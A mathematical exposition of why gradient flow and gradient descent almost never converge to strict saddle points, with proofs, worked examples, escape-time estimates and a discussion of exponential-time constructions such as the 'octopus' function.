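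Hu and Li (2017), in *On the fast convergence of random perturbations of the gradient flow*, study gradient flow with a small amount of noise and use the Hartman–Grobman map to linearize the flow near each saddle. For this they assume that every eigenvalue at a saddle is bounded away from zero. Their estimates must also hold uniformly over all starting points near the saddle, so they add the assumption that the map is twice continuously differentiable. This holds if there are no resonances, which are equations that express one eigenvalue as a sum of two or more eigenvalues, repeats allowed. Even the simple saddle at the origin of the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² has a resonance, because its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, and 1 = 1 + 1 + (−1).

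## Why almost no starting point converges to a strict saddle

The cone theorem doesn't cover starts outside the cone, and some of those converge to the saddle. For ½x² − ½y² + x²y, the starts on the curve y ≈ x²/3 do. To show that such starts are rare, we can apply the cone inequality to the difference between two trajectories instead of the displacement from x*.

### Two trajectories that never leave

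Take two different trajectories x₁(t) and x₂(t) that both stay for ever in the ball of radius r around a strict saddle x*, and let w = x₁ − x₂. Averaging the Hessian along the segment from x₂ to x₁ gives

w' = −(∇f(x₁) − ∇f(x₂)) = −Āw, where Ā = ∫₀¹ ∇²f(x₂ + sw) ds.

The ball is convex, so it contains the whole segment, and every Hessian on the segment differs from H by at most ρr. Therefore ‖Ā − H‖ ≤ ρr. This is twice the bound for a single trajectory, because the segment no longer starts at x*, where the error is zero.

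The cone argument used only an equation of this form, so it carries over with ρr in place of ε. Let Δp be the part of w along the negative-eigenvalue directions and Δq the rest. Then

d‖Δp‖/dt ≥ γ‖Δp‖ − ρr‖w‖ and d‖Δq‖/dt ≤ ρr‖w‖.

Suppose r < γ/(2√2ρ), which is about 0.35γ/ρ. If w starts in the cone ‖Δq‖ ≤ ‖Δp‖, it stays there, and

‖Δp(t)‖ ≥ ‖Δp(0)‖e^((γ − √2ρr)t).

Two points of the ball are never more than 2r apart, so at least one of the trajectories has to leave by the time the right side reaches 2r. We assumed that neither leaves. Therefore w cannot start in the cone, and any two different starts whose trajectories stay in the ball satisfy

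‖Δp(0)‖ < ‖Δq(0)‖.

The centre-stable set of x* consists of the starting points in the ball whose trajectories stay there forever. By the inequality, no two of these points have the same q, so q determines p on this set. The resulting function p = φ(q) is 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its value changes by no more than its argument does. The centre-stable set lies in the graph of φ over the non-negative eigenspace, which is spanned by the eigenvectors of H with zero or positive eigenvalues.

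Such a graph has zero volume. Let k ≥ 1 be the number of negative eigenvalues, and divide the part of the non-negative eigenspace inside the ball into cubes of side h. The number of cubes grows like h^(−(d−k)). Over each cube, φ varies by at most a constant times h, so that piece of the graph fits in a box of volume at most a constant times h^d. The total volume of the boxes is therefore at most a constant times h^k, which goes to zero as h does. At a local maximum where every eigenvalue is negative, the non-negative eigenspace is a single point and the centre-stable set contains only x*.

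Widening the cone also bounds the slope of the graph. Excluding differences with ‖Δq‖ ≤ K‖Δp‖ makes φ Lipschitz with constant 1/K, and for large K this exclusion holds in a ball of radius about γ/(Kρ). Trajectories that stay closer to the saddle must therefore start on a flatter graph, so the centre-stable set is tangent to the non-negative eigenspace at x*.

### The stable and centre-stable manifold theorems

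The two-trajectory argument shows that the centre-stable set is thin, but not that it is a smooth surface, or even that it contains any point besides x*. The classical theorems prove both. When H has no zero eigenvalue, the stable manifold theorem applies, and the surface's dimension is the number of positive eigenvalues.

If H has zero eigenvalues as well, we need the centre-stable manifold theorem, which Lee and colleagues quote from a textbook by Michael Shub in their 2017 paper. It gives a smooth surface, tangent to the non-negative eigenspace, that contains every trajectory staying in some small ball around x*. The surface may contain other points too, and it need not be unique. Consider

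f(x, y) = ⅓x³ − ½y²,

whose Hessian at the origin has eigenvalues 0 and −1. The flow is x' = −x², y' = y. Starts with y = 0 and x ≥ 0 approach the origin, while those with y = 0 and x < 0 drift away from it, so the centre-stable set is a half-line. The x-axis is a centre-stable manifold. So is the half-line joined to the curve y = Ce^(1/x) for x < 0, for any constant C, because that curve is a path of the flow and meets the axis smoothly at the origin. All these curves contain the half-line, and any one of them would do for proving that it has measure zero.

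One way to construct the surface is to take the flat non-negative eigenspace, find the starts that reach it after time t, and let t grow. For the system x' = −x, y' = y + x² we can do this exactly. The starts that reach the line y = 0 at time t form the curve

y = −(x²/3)(1 − e^(−3t)),

which converges to the trapped curve y = −x²/3.

Muşat and Boumal work with discrete maps and build the curved surface from which they measure the unstable component in a similar way. If the linear part of a map stretches the unstable directions by a factor of at least μ, and the remainder has a small Lipschitz constant ε, then one step multiplies the distance from the surface by at least μ − 2ε, which their assumptions make larger than 1. A trajectory that stays near the saddle remains a bounded distance from the surface, so that distance must have been zero from the start. This is close to the two-trajectory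 argument, where the second trajectory starts on the surface at the same q as the first.

Their version also covers methods whose map changes from step to step, such as gradient descent with shrinking steps. The surface then changes at every step too. They leave open whether these surfaces are smooth, but the surfaces are Lipschitz graphs, which is enough for them to have measure zero. The maps must share the same unstable directions. As a counterexample without this condition, Muşat and Boumal give two matrices that each double the length of some vector, but send every point to the origin when applied in a certain order for six steps.

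### From one ball to the whole space

A random starting point is usually far from any saddle, so we still have to follow its trajectory into the ball. Let Φ_t be the map that takes a starting point x(0) to x(t). If a trajectory converges to x*, it stays in the ball from some time on, so Φ_n(x(0)) lies in the centre-stable set for some whole number n. This means x(0) lies in the preimage of the centre-stable set under Φ_n.

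This larger set also has measure zero, because Φ_n is smoothly invertible. To undo it, run the flow backwards, which means solving x' = +∇f(x). (Some backward trajectories diverge in finite time, so Φ_n may cover only part of the space, but the inverse is smooth where it exists.) The factor by which the flow changes volumes near a starting point x₀ is

det DΦ_t(x₀) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ tr ∇²f(x(s)) ds),

where DΦ_t is the matrix of partial derivatives of Φ_t and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The factor may be tiny, but it is never zero. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, prove the step from here to measure zero. On a small enough region the inverse map stretches distances by at most some factor K, so it multiplies the volume of a ball by at most K^d. If balls of arbitrarily small total volume can cover a set, the same is then true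 of its image under the inverse.

This step fails if the loss has kinks, a problem that Swenson, Murray and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed Gradient Flow*, point out. A non-smooth flow can press a region of positive volume into a set of measure zero in finite time. Here is an example:

f(x, y) = ½x² − ½y² + max(0, x − 1)|y|.

Near the origin this loss is the plain quadratic saddle. For x > 1 the last term has a kink along the x-axis, which pulls y towards zero from both sides. From (3, 0.5) the flow reaches the axis at t ≈ 0.44, slides along it past x = 1, and converges to the saddle. Every start close to (3, 0.5) also converges there, so a set of starting points with positive area converges to a strict saddle, even though the loss is smooth around that saddle. Networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, s) for an input s, have losses with kinks, so the global claim needs a separate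 argument for them.

For one saddle of a smooth loss the proof is now complete, since there are only countably many times n and a countable union of measure-zero sets has measure zero. It extends at once to countably many saddles. Many losses have a continuum of them, however, and an uncountable union of measure-zero sets can fill the whole space, as parallel lines fill a plane. Panageas and Piliouras give an example in three variables,

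f(x, y, z) = 2xy + 2xz − 2x − y − z,

which has a line of critical points (½, s, 1 − s), one for each real number s. At each of them the Hessian has eigenvalues 2√2, 0 and −2√2.

Their solution is to choose a ball around every strict saddle and then discard all but countably many of the balls, while still covering every strict saddle. This is possible because any collection of open balls in d-dimensional space has a countable subcollection that covers the same region (Lindelöf's lemma). If a trajectory converges to a strict saddle, one of the remaining balls contains that saddle, and the trajectory eventually stays in that ball. The ball may be centred on a different saddle, but the local claim still applies because it covers every trajectory that stays in the ball, not only those that converge to its centre. In the example above, the starts that converge to some point of the line of saddles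 form the plane √2(x − ½) = y + z − 1, which contains a separate line of starts for each saddle but has no volume.

Together these steps prove the avoidance theorem for gradient flow. If f is twice continuously differentiable, the set of starting points from which the flow converges to a strict saddle has measure zero. The flow therefore converges to a strict saddle with probability zero when its starting point is drawn from a probability density. As in the cone theorem, a continuous Hessian is enough because the balls can have different radii.

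### Who proved what

The 2016 theorem of Lee and colleagues for gradient descent applies to functions with countably many saddles and to step sizes below 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds the size of the Hessian's eigenvalues. The step-size limit makes each step of descent invertible. Later that year, Panageas and Piliouras removed the restriction to countably many saddles. They also showed that the bound ℓ only has to hold on a convex region that gradient descent never leaves, so the theorem applies to the two-valley function, whose curvature is unbounded on the plane.

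Swenson and colleagues describe gradient flow's avoidance of strict saddles as a well-established consequence of the classical stable manifold theorem. They prove a version for several agents that each hold part of the loss and exchange their estimates over a network, where the classical theorem does not generally apply. *Learning deep linear neural networks* (2019) proves avoidance explicitly for ordinary gradient flow, including on curved spaces, assuming that every trajectory exists for all time. The proof samples the flow at multiples of a short time 1/n and applies the discrete-time theorem to the resulting map. Achour and colleagues prove the local claim in a similar way with n = 1, for any smooth flow whose linear part has an expanding direction.

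Murray and colleagues proved the result for normalized gradient flow, for a single strict saddle and for losses whose Hessians have no zero eigenvalues at saddles. Normalized flow follows the same paths as ordinary gradient flow, so the same starting points converge to saddles under both. The covering argument removes the condition on the eigenvalues. Murray and colleagues stress that the result gives no bound on the time to escape or to converge.

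### Trajectories that never settle

The avoidance theorem rules out convergence to a strict saddle from almost every starting point, but it does not guarantee that the trajectory converges at all. Lee and colleagues note that the theorem holds trivially when the iterates do not converge. In the three-variable example, almost every trajectory goes to infinity while the loss falls without bound. Most training losses cannot fall below zero, but the weights can still grow forever.

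A bounded trajectory may also fail to converge. Moon (2026), in *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization*, points out that stable-manifold arguments rule out convergence to any single strict saddle, but not a trajectory that approaches a continuum of saddles without converging to a point. Such a trajectory gets closer and closer to the continuum while moving along it, so it need not stay in any one of the small balls, and the local claim does not apply to it. This possibility has to be ruled out in the problem Moon studies, approximating a matrix by a product of two vectors, because the critical points that are not minima form a continuum there. Moon does this for gradient descent, using a quantity that increases at every step.

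A more general remedy exists for real-analytic losses, those that agree with their Taylor series near every point. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh, trained on squared error, have losses of this kind. Near any critical point, an analytic loss satisfies the Łojasiewicz inequality

|f(x) − c|^θ ≤ C‖∇f(x)‖,

where c is the value of f at the critical point, and C > 0 and θ between 0 and 1 are constants. Write h = f(x(t)) − c for the loss still to be lost on the way to the limiting value c. Since h' = −‖∇f‖²,

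d/dt h^(1−θ) = −(1 − θ)h^(−θ)‖∇f‖² ≤ −((1 − θ)/C)‖∇f‖.

The flow moves at speed ‖∇f‖, so integrating shows that the remaining path has length at most Ch^(1−θ)/(1 − θ). Because this length is finite, the path converges to a single point. Achour and colleagues use an argument of this type to show that if a trajectory comes arbitrarily close to a compact connected component of the set of critical points, it converges to one point of that component. For an analytic loss, almost every trajectory that remains bounded therefore converges to a critical point that is not a strict saddle, which may be a local minimum or a non-strict saddle.

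### Tied neurons and other special starts

The probability-zero result assumes that the starting point is drawn from a density on the whole weight space. Someone who sets the weights by a rule may start in the exceptional set every time. Take the two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)², whose flow is a' = b(1 − ab), b' = a(1 − ab). If we draw a at random and set b = −a, then b = −a for all later times and a' = −a(1 + a²), so both weights decay to zero and the flow converges to the strict saddle at the origin. The theorem does not rule this out, because the starting point always lies on a line and its distribution therefore has no density on the plane.

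Identical neurons cause the same problem in larger networks. Let S be the operation that swaps all the weights, incoming and outgoing, of two neurons in the same hidden layer. The swap doesn't change the function the network computes, so f(Sx) = f(x), and the chain rule gives ∇f(Sx) = S∇f(x). So if x(t) is a trajectory of gradient flow, Sx(t) is one too. If the neurons start out identical, the two trajectories have the same starting point, and because only one trajectory passes through each point, Sx(t) = x(t) for all t. The neurons therefore stay identical throughout training and act as a single neuron with its output doubled.

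A small example shows how this leads into a saddle. A linear network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs is trained to reproduce the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). Neuron i has incoming weight vector vᵢ and outgoing weight vector aᵢ, so the network multiplies its input by the matrix W = a₁v₁ᵀ + a₂v₂ᵀ. The loss is ½‖W − I‖², which is half the sum of the squared entries of W − I, where I is the identity matrix. The loss can reach zero when the neurons differ, but identical neurons with shared weights v and a give W = 2avᵀ, which has rank one, and no rank-one matrix brings the loss below ½.

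Suppose also that a = v at the start. The flow preserves this equality and reduces to v' = v(1 − 2‖v‖²), so v keeps its direction while its length tends to 1/√2. At the limit, the gradient of the full loss is zero and the loss is ½. The Hessian there has eigenvalue −1 in a direction that moves the neurons apart, perpendicular to v, so the limit is a strict saddle. A flow that starts on the tied subspace never acquires a component in that direction.

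The next table compares two starts. In the tied start, both neurons have aᵢ = vᵢ = (0.1, 0). In the other, the second coordinate is 0.001 for the first neuron and −0.001 for the second.

| Time t | Loss, tied neurons | Loss, neurons 0.002 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.285 |
| 8 | 0.500 | 0.001 |

Setting every weight to the same constant makes the neurons in each hidden layer identical, and they stay identical under the flow. Setting every weight to zero stops the flow entirely in a linear network with at least two layers, because the gradient with respect to each weight contains a factor from another layer and so vanishes. Achour and colleagues show that this point is a saddle whenever the training inputs X and targets Y are correlated, meaning that XYᵀ is not zero. The saddle is strict with two layers but not with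 three or more, where the Hessian is zero.

Training on random batches of data does not separate identical neurons either, because the exchange S leaves the loss on each batch unchanged. Drawing each neuron's initial weights independently from a density makes the neurons start out different with probability one.

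## How long escape takes, and in which direction the flow leaves

On a quadratic saddle the exit time is T = (1/γ) log(r/δ), where δ is the initial size of the unstable component. For starts in the cone, a varying Hessian adds only a bounded delay. Predicting the exit time in training requires knowing δ, which is random because networks start from random weights. Its typical size depends on the number of dimensions.

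### Random starts in many dimensions

Suppose the saddle has a single unstable direction. Draw each of the d coordinates of the displacement from a normal distribution with standard deviation s/√d. For large d the start then lies at a distance close to s from the saddle. No direction is special, so the unstable component gets an average share of the squared distance, and δ is about s/√d. Putting this into the formula gives

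T ≈ (1/γ) [log(r/s) + ½ log d].

The dimension d adds (1/2γ) log d to the exit time. With γ = 1, a million dimensions add 6.9 units of time and a billion add 10.4. If k directions share the escape rate γ, the unstable component has size about s√(k/d), and the added time shrinks to (1/2γ) log(d/k).

In the simulations of *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, the escape time grew roughly linearly with log d. *On the Gap Between Strict-Saddles and True Convexity* (2017) proves that any method that uses a d × d matrix M only by multiplying vectors by it needs at least order log d multiplications to approximate the leading eigenvector of M. Minimising −xᵀMx over unit vectors finds this eigenvector, and if the eigenvalues of M are distinct, every critical point that is not a minimum is a strict saddle. On a strongly convex loss, by contrast, the convergence rate of gradient descent does not depend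 on d.

A better starting point can remove the term. One established method for phase retrieval, the task of recovering a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements, first computes an eigenvector so that it can start along the direction of negative curvature. Dixit and colleagues argue that this computationally intensive step is not always necessary, because a small unstable component is enough for gradient descent to leave a ball of radius ε in a number of steps of order log(1/ε).

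*Boundary Conditions for Linear Exit Time Gradient Trajectories Around Saddle Points* (2021) guarantees an exit time of order log(1/ε), for a first-order approximation of gradient descent, if the unstable component makes up a share of order 1/log(1/ε) of the displacement. For a random start in a million dimensions, that share is about 0.001, which, ignoring constants, meets the condition only if ε is below about e^(−1000). The condition is sufficient but far from necessary, because in the quadratic model such a start still leaves in about 7/γ units of time.

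### The tail of the exit time

The trajectory is still in the ball at time t if δ is smaller than re^(−γt). (As before, this ignores the part of the distance that q contributes.) A normal variable with standard deviation s/√d falls that close to zero with probability

P(T > t) ≈ 0.8 (r√d/s) e^(−γt)

once the right side is small. So each additional 1/γ of waiting is e times less likely than the last, and the mean exit time is finite. It equals about (1/γ)[log(r√d/s) + 0.64], and the standard deviation is about 1.1/γ whatever the dimension and the radius. The next table takes γ = 1 and s = r, a start at about the edge of the ball.

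| Dimension d | Mean exit time | Exceeded by one start in 100 | Exceeded by one start in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 | 6.7 | 15.9 |
| 10⁶ | 7.5 | 11.3 | 20.5 |
| 10⁹ | 11.0 | 14.7 | 24.0 |

Gradient flow is less likely to stay near a saddle for a long time when there are more unstable directions. It stays until time t only if its starting point has a component smaller than re^(−γᵢt) along every unstable direction i, and the volume of such starting points shrinks like e^(−(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)t).

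The two-trajectory argument from the avoidance proof carries this over to losses that are not quadratic. Suppose H has no zero eigenvalue and r < γ/(2√2ρ). Take a start well inside the ball, find the point of the centre-stable set with the same q, and let δ now stand for the distance between the two. The trajectory from the second point never leaves the ball, so the one from the first must leave by time

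T ≤ log(2r/δ) / (γ − √2ρr).

Unlike the earlier cone theorem, this result also covers starting points outside the cone. If there is one unstable direction and the starting point is drawn from a bounded density, the probability that it lies within distance δ of the surface is at most a constant times δ, so the probability of a long stay near the saddle again falls exponentially with the length of the stay. *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows* (2026) derives the same logarithmic escape time, up to a bounded correction, for a particular gradient flow on matrices.

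The worst case, by contrast, is infinite at every saddle and for every radius, as the exit-time formula suggests. Murray and colleagues attribute the poor performance of gradient descent on high-dimensional problems with many saddles to this. That diagnosis is too pessimistic for a single saddle and a random start, where the tail estimate gives a stay twenty units longer than usual a probability of about e^(−20), or two in a billion. The worst case matters when something other than chance, such as an earlier saddle, places the trajectory close to the trapped set.

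### Long waits on short paths

A trajectory that spends a long time near a saddle does not travel far there. Let κ be the condition number of H, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue in absolute value. Murray and colleagues prove that if H is invertible and r is small enough, every trajectory that does not converge to the saddle has length at most 5√κ·r inside the ball. Under normalized gradient flow, which moves at speed 1, such a trajectory therefore leaves the ball within time 5√κ·r.

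The proof compares how much the loss can fall near the saddle with how fast it falls along the trajectory. Let λ_max and λ_min be the largest and smallest absolute eigenvalues of H, and measure the distance from the saddle by e = √(uᵀ|H|u), where |H| is H with every eigenvalue replaced by its absolute value. To leading order, the loss differs from its value at the saddle by at most ½e², and the gradient has length at least √λ_min·e, which bounds the rate ‖∇f‖ at which the loss falls under normalized flow.

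Over all the times at which e ≤ η, the loss can fall by at most η², from ½η² above the saddle's value to ½η² below it. The integral of e over these times is therefore at most η²/√λ_min, so the flow can spend a time of at most 2η/√λ_min in the shell where e lies between η/2 and η. The same bound holds for each successive inner shell, with η halved each time, and the bounds sum to 4η/√λ_min. Since the ball of radius r lies inside the region e ≤ √λ_max·r, setting η = √λ_max·r gives 4√κ·r. With the neglected higher-order terms included, the constant can be any number above 4, but a constant closer to 4 requires a smaller ball. Murray and colleagues use 5.

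On a quadratic saddle, the path length is also at most 2√d·r, however badly conditioned H is. Each coordinate along an eigenvector moves in only one direction, so the path is no longer than the sum of the distances the d coordinates cover. That sum is at most √d times the distance between the entry and exit points, which are at most 2r apart. Murray and colleagues compare the path at an ill-conditioned saddle to a "Manhattan route", which follows one eigenvector at a time.

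Normalizing the gradient removes the delay at a single saddle, but the guarantee requires an invertible Hessian, which a network with flat directions does not have. Normalization also gives no useful bound on the time for a whole run. Murray and colleagues bound the total time to reach a minimum by multiplying the time per critical point by the number of critical points that fit into a ball of radius R around the origin. That number can be as large as ((R + r)/r)^d, which is 3^d when R = 2r.

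### The direction of exit

With several unstable directions, the flow leaves mainly along the fastest one. Take two escape rates γ₁ > γ₂, and let both components start at size δ. The first reaches r at time T = (1/γ₁) log(r/δ). The size of the second relative to the first is then

e^(−(γ₁ − γ₂)T) = (δ/r)^(1 − γ₂/γ₁).

For γ₂ = γ₁/2 and δ/r = 10⁻⁴ this is 1%. The alignment depends on the gap between the rates multiplied by the time that the flow has to exploit it, so trajectories that start closer to the saddle leave in a purer direction:

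| γ₂/γ₁ | Relative size of the second component, δ/r = 10⁻⁴ | Relative size, δ/r = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.9 | 40% | 16% |
| 0.99 | 91% | 83% |

The fastest direction dominates only if its growth rate is well above the others. If the rates are equal, the ratio of the components never changes. On the loss −½x² − ½y², for example, the flow moves straight away from the origin, so its exit direction is set by where it starts.

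Alignment also fails if the starting point has little or no component along the fastest direction, in which case the flow leaves along the second-fastest. If the second-fastest component starts at δ, it reaches r first when the fastest component starts below r(δ/r)^(γ₁/γ₂). For random starts at scale δ, the probability of this is of order (δ/r)^(γ₁/γ₂ − 1), or about one in ten thousand when γ₂ = γ₁/2 and δ/r = 10⁻⁴.

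The exit direction can determine where the flow ends up. *On gradient flows initialized near maxima* (Belabbas, 2021) proves that, for a typical smooth function on a closed surface or its higher-dimensional analogue, each local maximum has two associated minima, which may coincide, as they do for the height function on a sphere. As a ball around the maximum shrinks, the fraction of starting points in it that flow to one of these two minima tends to 1, however many other minima the function has.

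The proof follows the estimate above. Two paths leave the maximum along the fastest direction, one each way. "Typical" means that the fastest rate is unique and that both paths end at minima rather than saddles. Every path that leaves close enough to one of these two ends at the same minimum as that path. The remaining starting points fill a region whose share of the ball shrinks like δ^(γ₁/γ₂ − 1). If the top rates are equal, the maximum can have infinitely many fastest paths, as in Belabbas's example of the round peak −‖x‖².

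This theorem concerns maxima, where every direction is unstable. It is also relevant to saddles, because the paths leaving a saddle form an unstable surface on which the saddle is a local maximum. A trajectory near the saddle approaches this surface as its stable components decay. However, extending the theorem to saddles requires controlling the interaction between the stable and unstable components, and the smooth change of coordinates that Belabbas uses at a maximum is not always available at a saddle.

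*Gradient Extremals, Talwegs, Valleys, and Directional Alignment for Generic Gradient Descent* (Bégout, Bolte and colleagues, 2026) concerns the direction in which trajectories approach a local minimum, not the direction in which they leave a saddle. It assumes that the loss grows without bound far from the origin and that the Hessian's eigenvalues are distinct and non-zero at every critical point. From almost every starting point, the flow then converges to a minimum and approaches it along the Hessian eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, which is the direction of the valley floor (the "talweg" of the title).

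If the smallest Hessian eigenvalues at the minimum are λ₁ < λ₂, the angle to this line shrinks like e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t) for a quadratic loss. For smooth losses that satisfy a non-resonance condition, Bégout and colleagues prove a bound set by the slower of two terms, e^(−(λ₂ − λ₁)t) and e^(−λ₁t). They show that the angle can shrink only like e^(−λ₁t) with the loss ½λ₁x² + ½λ₂y² + ax²y, where λ₂ > 2λ₁, because the slow coordinate x keeps pushing y away from zero. They also prove that if a set of starting points with positive volume flows towards the minimum, the fraction of its volume inside any given valley around the floor tends to 1.

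For saddles, they note only that the same analysis applies to trajectories that converge to the saddle, which happens from almost no starting point. Still, the analysis suggests that a trajectory that comes very near a saddle tends to approach along the direction of weakest upward curvature. By the calculation above, it then tends to leave along the direction of strongest downward curvature.

Near a maximum of f, almost every path of the flow is tangent to the slowest escaping direction, even though the flow can leave almost entirely along the fastest one. The tangency follows from the theorem of Bégout and colleagues, because a maximum of f is a minimum of −f, and the flow run backwards in time converges to it. With γ₂ = γ₁/2, for example, every path off the axes has the form c₂ = C√c₁, up to signs, which is tangent to the slow axis at the origin. In units where r = 1, the path through (10⁻⁴,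 10⁻⁴) has C = 0.01. At c₁ = 10⁻⁶, the slow component is ten times the fast one, but at c₁ = 1, where the trajectory leaves, it is a hundredth of the fast one. A flow that starts at (10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁴) never travels the part of the path that follows the slow direction, because that part is closer to the maximum than the starting point.

### Several saddles in sequence

So far we have assumed that the starting point is random relative to the saddle. This assumption can fail when a trajectory arrives from another saddle, because its coordinates along directions of positive curvature shrank while it was near that saddle. If the flow can leave the next saddle only along one of those directions, it arrives very close to the trapped set.

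Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, built a loss on this principle. Its basic piece has two saddles. Near the first, at the origin, the loss is −½γx₁² + ½Λx₂², where Λ > γ is the positive curvature. Once x₁ reaches 1, the loss becomes ½Λ(x₁ − 2)² − ½γx₂², up to a constant, with a saddle at (2, 0). The flow escapes the first saddle along x₁ and must escape the second along x₂.

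Let both coordinates start at δ < 1. The flow leaves the first saddle when δe^(γT₁) = 1, so T₁ = (1/γ) log(1/δ). Meanwhile x₂ shrinks to δe^(−ΛT₁). At the second saddle it grows again at rate γ and has to reach 1, which takes

T₂ = (1/γ) [log(1/δ) + ΛT₁] = T₁ + (Λ/γ)T₁ = ((Λ + γ)/γ) T₁.

The first term is the time that x₂ would have needed anyway, and the second makes up for the shrinkage. With a third saddle, x₃ shrinks during both earlier waits, and the same calculation gives T₃ = ((Λ + γ)/γ)T₂. Every further saddle multiplies the wait by the same factor. Here are the waits for γ = 1, Λ = 2 and δ = 0.1, ignoring the time that the flow takes to cross from one saddle to the next:

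| Saddle | Size of the escaping coordinate on arrival | Wait at this saddle | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻¹ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁹ | 20.7 | 29.9 |
| 4 | 10⁻²⁷ | 62.2 | 92.1 |
| 5 | 10⁻⁸¹ | 186.5 | 278.6 |

A random start would have a roughly 10⁻⁸⁰ chance of landing as close to the fifth saddle's trapped set as this trajectory does. The tail estimate for a random start therefore does not apply to later saddles.

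The two-saddle loss above is discontinuous at the boundary between its pieces. Du and colleagues smooth it with polynomials of degree at most five and extend it to d dimensions. The new loss is defined on a winding tube, with saddles at (0, …, 0), (4τ, 0, …, 0), and so on up to (4τ, …, 4τ, 0), and a minimum at (4τ, …, 4τ), where τ is a constant. At each saddle exactly one coordinate has negative curvature. They then reflect the tube in every coordinate, producing 2^d copies that together contain the cube [−1, 1]^d and put the saddles in the interior. They call this shape an octopus. Finally, they use a classical extension theorem to extend the loss smoothly to the rest of the space, which the trajectories never enter.

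"Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points" constructs a function on which gradient descent with a step size of at most 1/ℓ, started uniformly at random in a cube, stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for e^(Ω(d)) steps. (Ω(d) means at least a constant times d.) This holds with probability one, because every starting point in the cube undergoes the same shrinkage. The function is bounded, and its gradient and Hessian have Lipschitz constants that grow at most polynomially in d, so extreme curvature does not cause the delay. The explicit lower bound is ((Λ + γ)/γ)^(d−1) steps. With the proof's values, Λ/γ = e ≈ 2.72, this is about 190 steps for d = 5 and 136,000 for d = 10.

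Du and colleagues ran gradient descent on this function in 5 and in 10 dimensions, for several values of Λ. The loss curves look like staircases, with one flat stretch for each saddle. Each stretch is longer than the last by a constant factor, which rises with (Λ + γ)/γ, as the derivation predicts. When they added occasional random perturbations, the flat stretches all had about the same length.

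The flow is held up because it moves slowly near the saddles, even though the distance to the minimum is modest. Along the tube, each coordinate first shrinks from at most 1 towards zero and then grows to 4τ, so the path has length at most (1 + 4τ)d. Normalized flow would cover it in time that grows linearly with d.

Passing a sequence of saddles can take exponential time even in two dimensions. *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* (Zuo, 2020) arranges n square blocks in the plane as a staircase. The flow leaves the odd blocks to the right and the even blocks upwards, so the two coordinates take turns growing and shrinking. After a coordinate grows to take the flow out of one block, it shrinks only during the wait in the next block, and then it must grow again. Each wait is therefore about Λ/γ times as long as the one before, a smaller factor than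 (Λ + γ)/γ. The total time is at least of order (Λ/γ)^n, which is exponential in the number of saddles instead of the dimension.

In Zuo's simulations with nine saddles, the waits grew as predicted until gradient descent stopped at one of the saddles. The escaping coordinate had come so close to the centre line of its block that the computer rounded the difference to zero. Adding independent noise at every step prevented this. The function has a Lipschitz gradient but lacks second derivatives at some points, so the avoidance theorem does not cover it. Zuo leaves open whether a function with a Lipschitz Hessian can do the same in the plane.

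### How special the construction is

The number of saddles does not by itself cause exponential delay. Consider the sum of d separate double wells,

f(x) = Σᵢ (¼xᵢ⁴ − ½xᵢ²).

Each coordinate has critical points at −1, 0 and 1, so for d = 10 the function has 59,049 critical points, of which 1,024 are minima, one is a maximum and 58,024 are strict saddles. But every coordinate near zero grows in size regardless of the others, so the escape time depends only on the coordinate that starts nearest to zero. For a uniform start in [−1, 1]^d, that coordinate has size about 1/d, and the escape time is about log d.

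The octopus differs because the coordinate needed at each saddle has positive curvature at all the earlier ones. If x₂ instead had negative curvature at the first saddle, it would grow during the first wait and shorten the second. The flow must also pass the saddles in a fixed order and come close to each one. Proofs that bound the total time need to limit the number of saddles the flow meets. The bound in *Information Geometry of Gradient Flows*, for instance, assumes that the trajectory comes near at most M saddles before it settles.

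Du and colleagues try to show that their start is not artificial. They first discuss two examples that they regard as unnatural. In one, the start lies in an exponentially thin band around the trapped line of a single saddle. In the other, the start lies a distance R up a long valley that leads to the saddle, and the escaping coordinate halves with every unit of distance. Gradient descent then needs about R steps to reach the saddle and about 1.7R more to leave it, so the delay is exponential only if the start is exponentially far away. Starting in the cube avoids both features. They also extend the theorem to any distribution that puts most of its probability in a box, which includes normal distributions. They do this by shifting and stretching the function to fit the box, so the hard function depends on the distribution, and the result does not show that any one loss is slow from every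 reasonable start.

"Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points" (Du et al., 2017) lists further limits of its result. The minima of its function lie outside the region where gradient descent starts, which Du et al. consider common in unconstrained problems. They leave open whether gradient descent can be as slow when a minimum lies inside that region, though they expect a similar construction to work. The result also does not rule out that gradient descent is fast on functions with special structure. Their example is finding the square root of a matrix, where earlier work showed that gradient descent from a reasonable random start stays away from all saddles and converges efficiently.

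The theorem therefore describes the worst case over smooth functions, and later work uses it that way. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) cites it to show that unperturbed gradient descent can take exponential time to leave a sequence of saddle regions, then derives the escape time for its own networks directly from their symmetries and conservation laws.

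## Finite steps and noise

Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step of gradient descent multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ, which exceeds 1 exactly when λ is negative, so a strict saddle is unstable at any step size η. On a quadratic saddle with escape rate γ, an unstable component of size δ reaches r after log(r/δ)/log(1 + ηγ) steps. Since log(1 + ηγ) is smaller than ηγ, this is always more than T/η, the number of steps implied by gradient flow's exit time T. Du and colleagues use the example loss x₁² − x₂² with η = ¼, which gives multipliers of ½ and 3/2. The unstable component then takes 18 steps to grow from 0.001 to 1, against about 14 for the flow.

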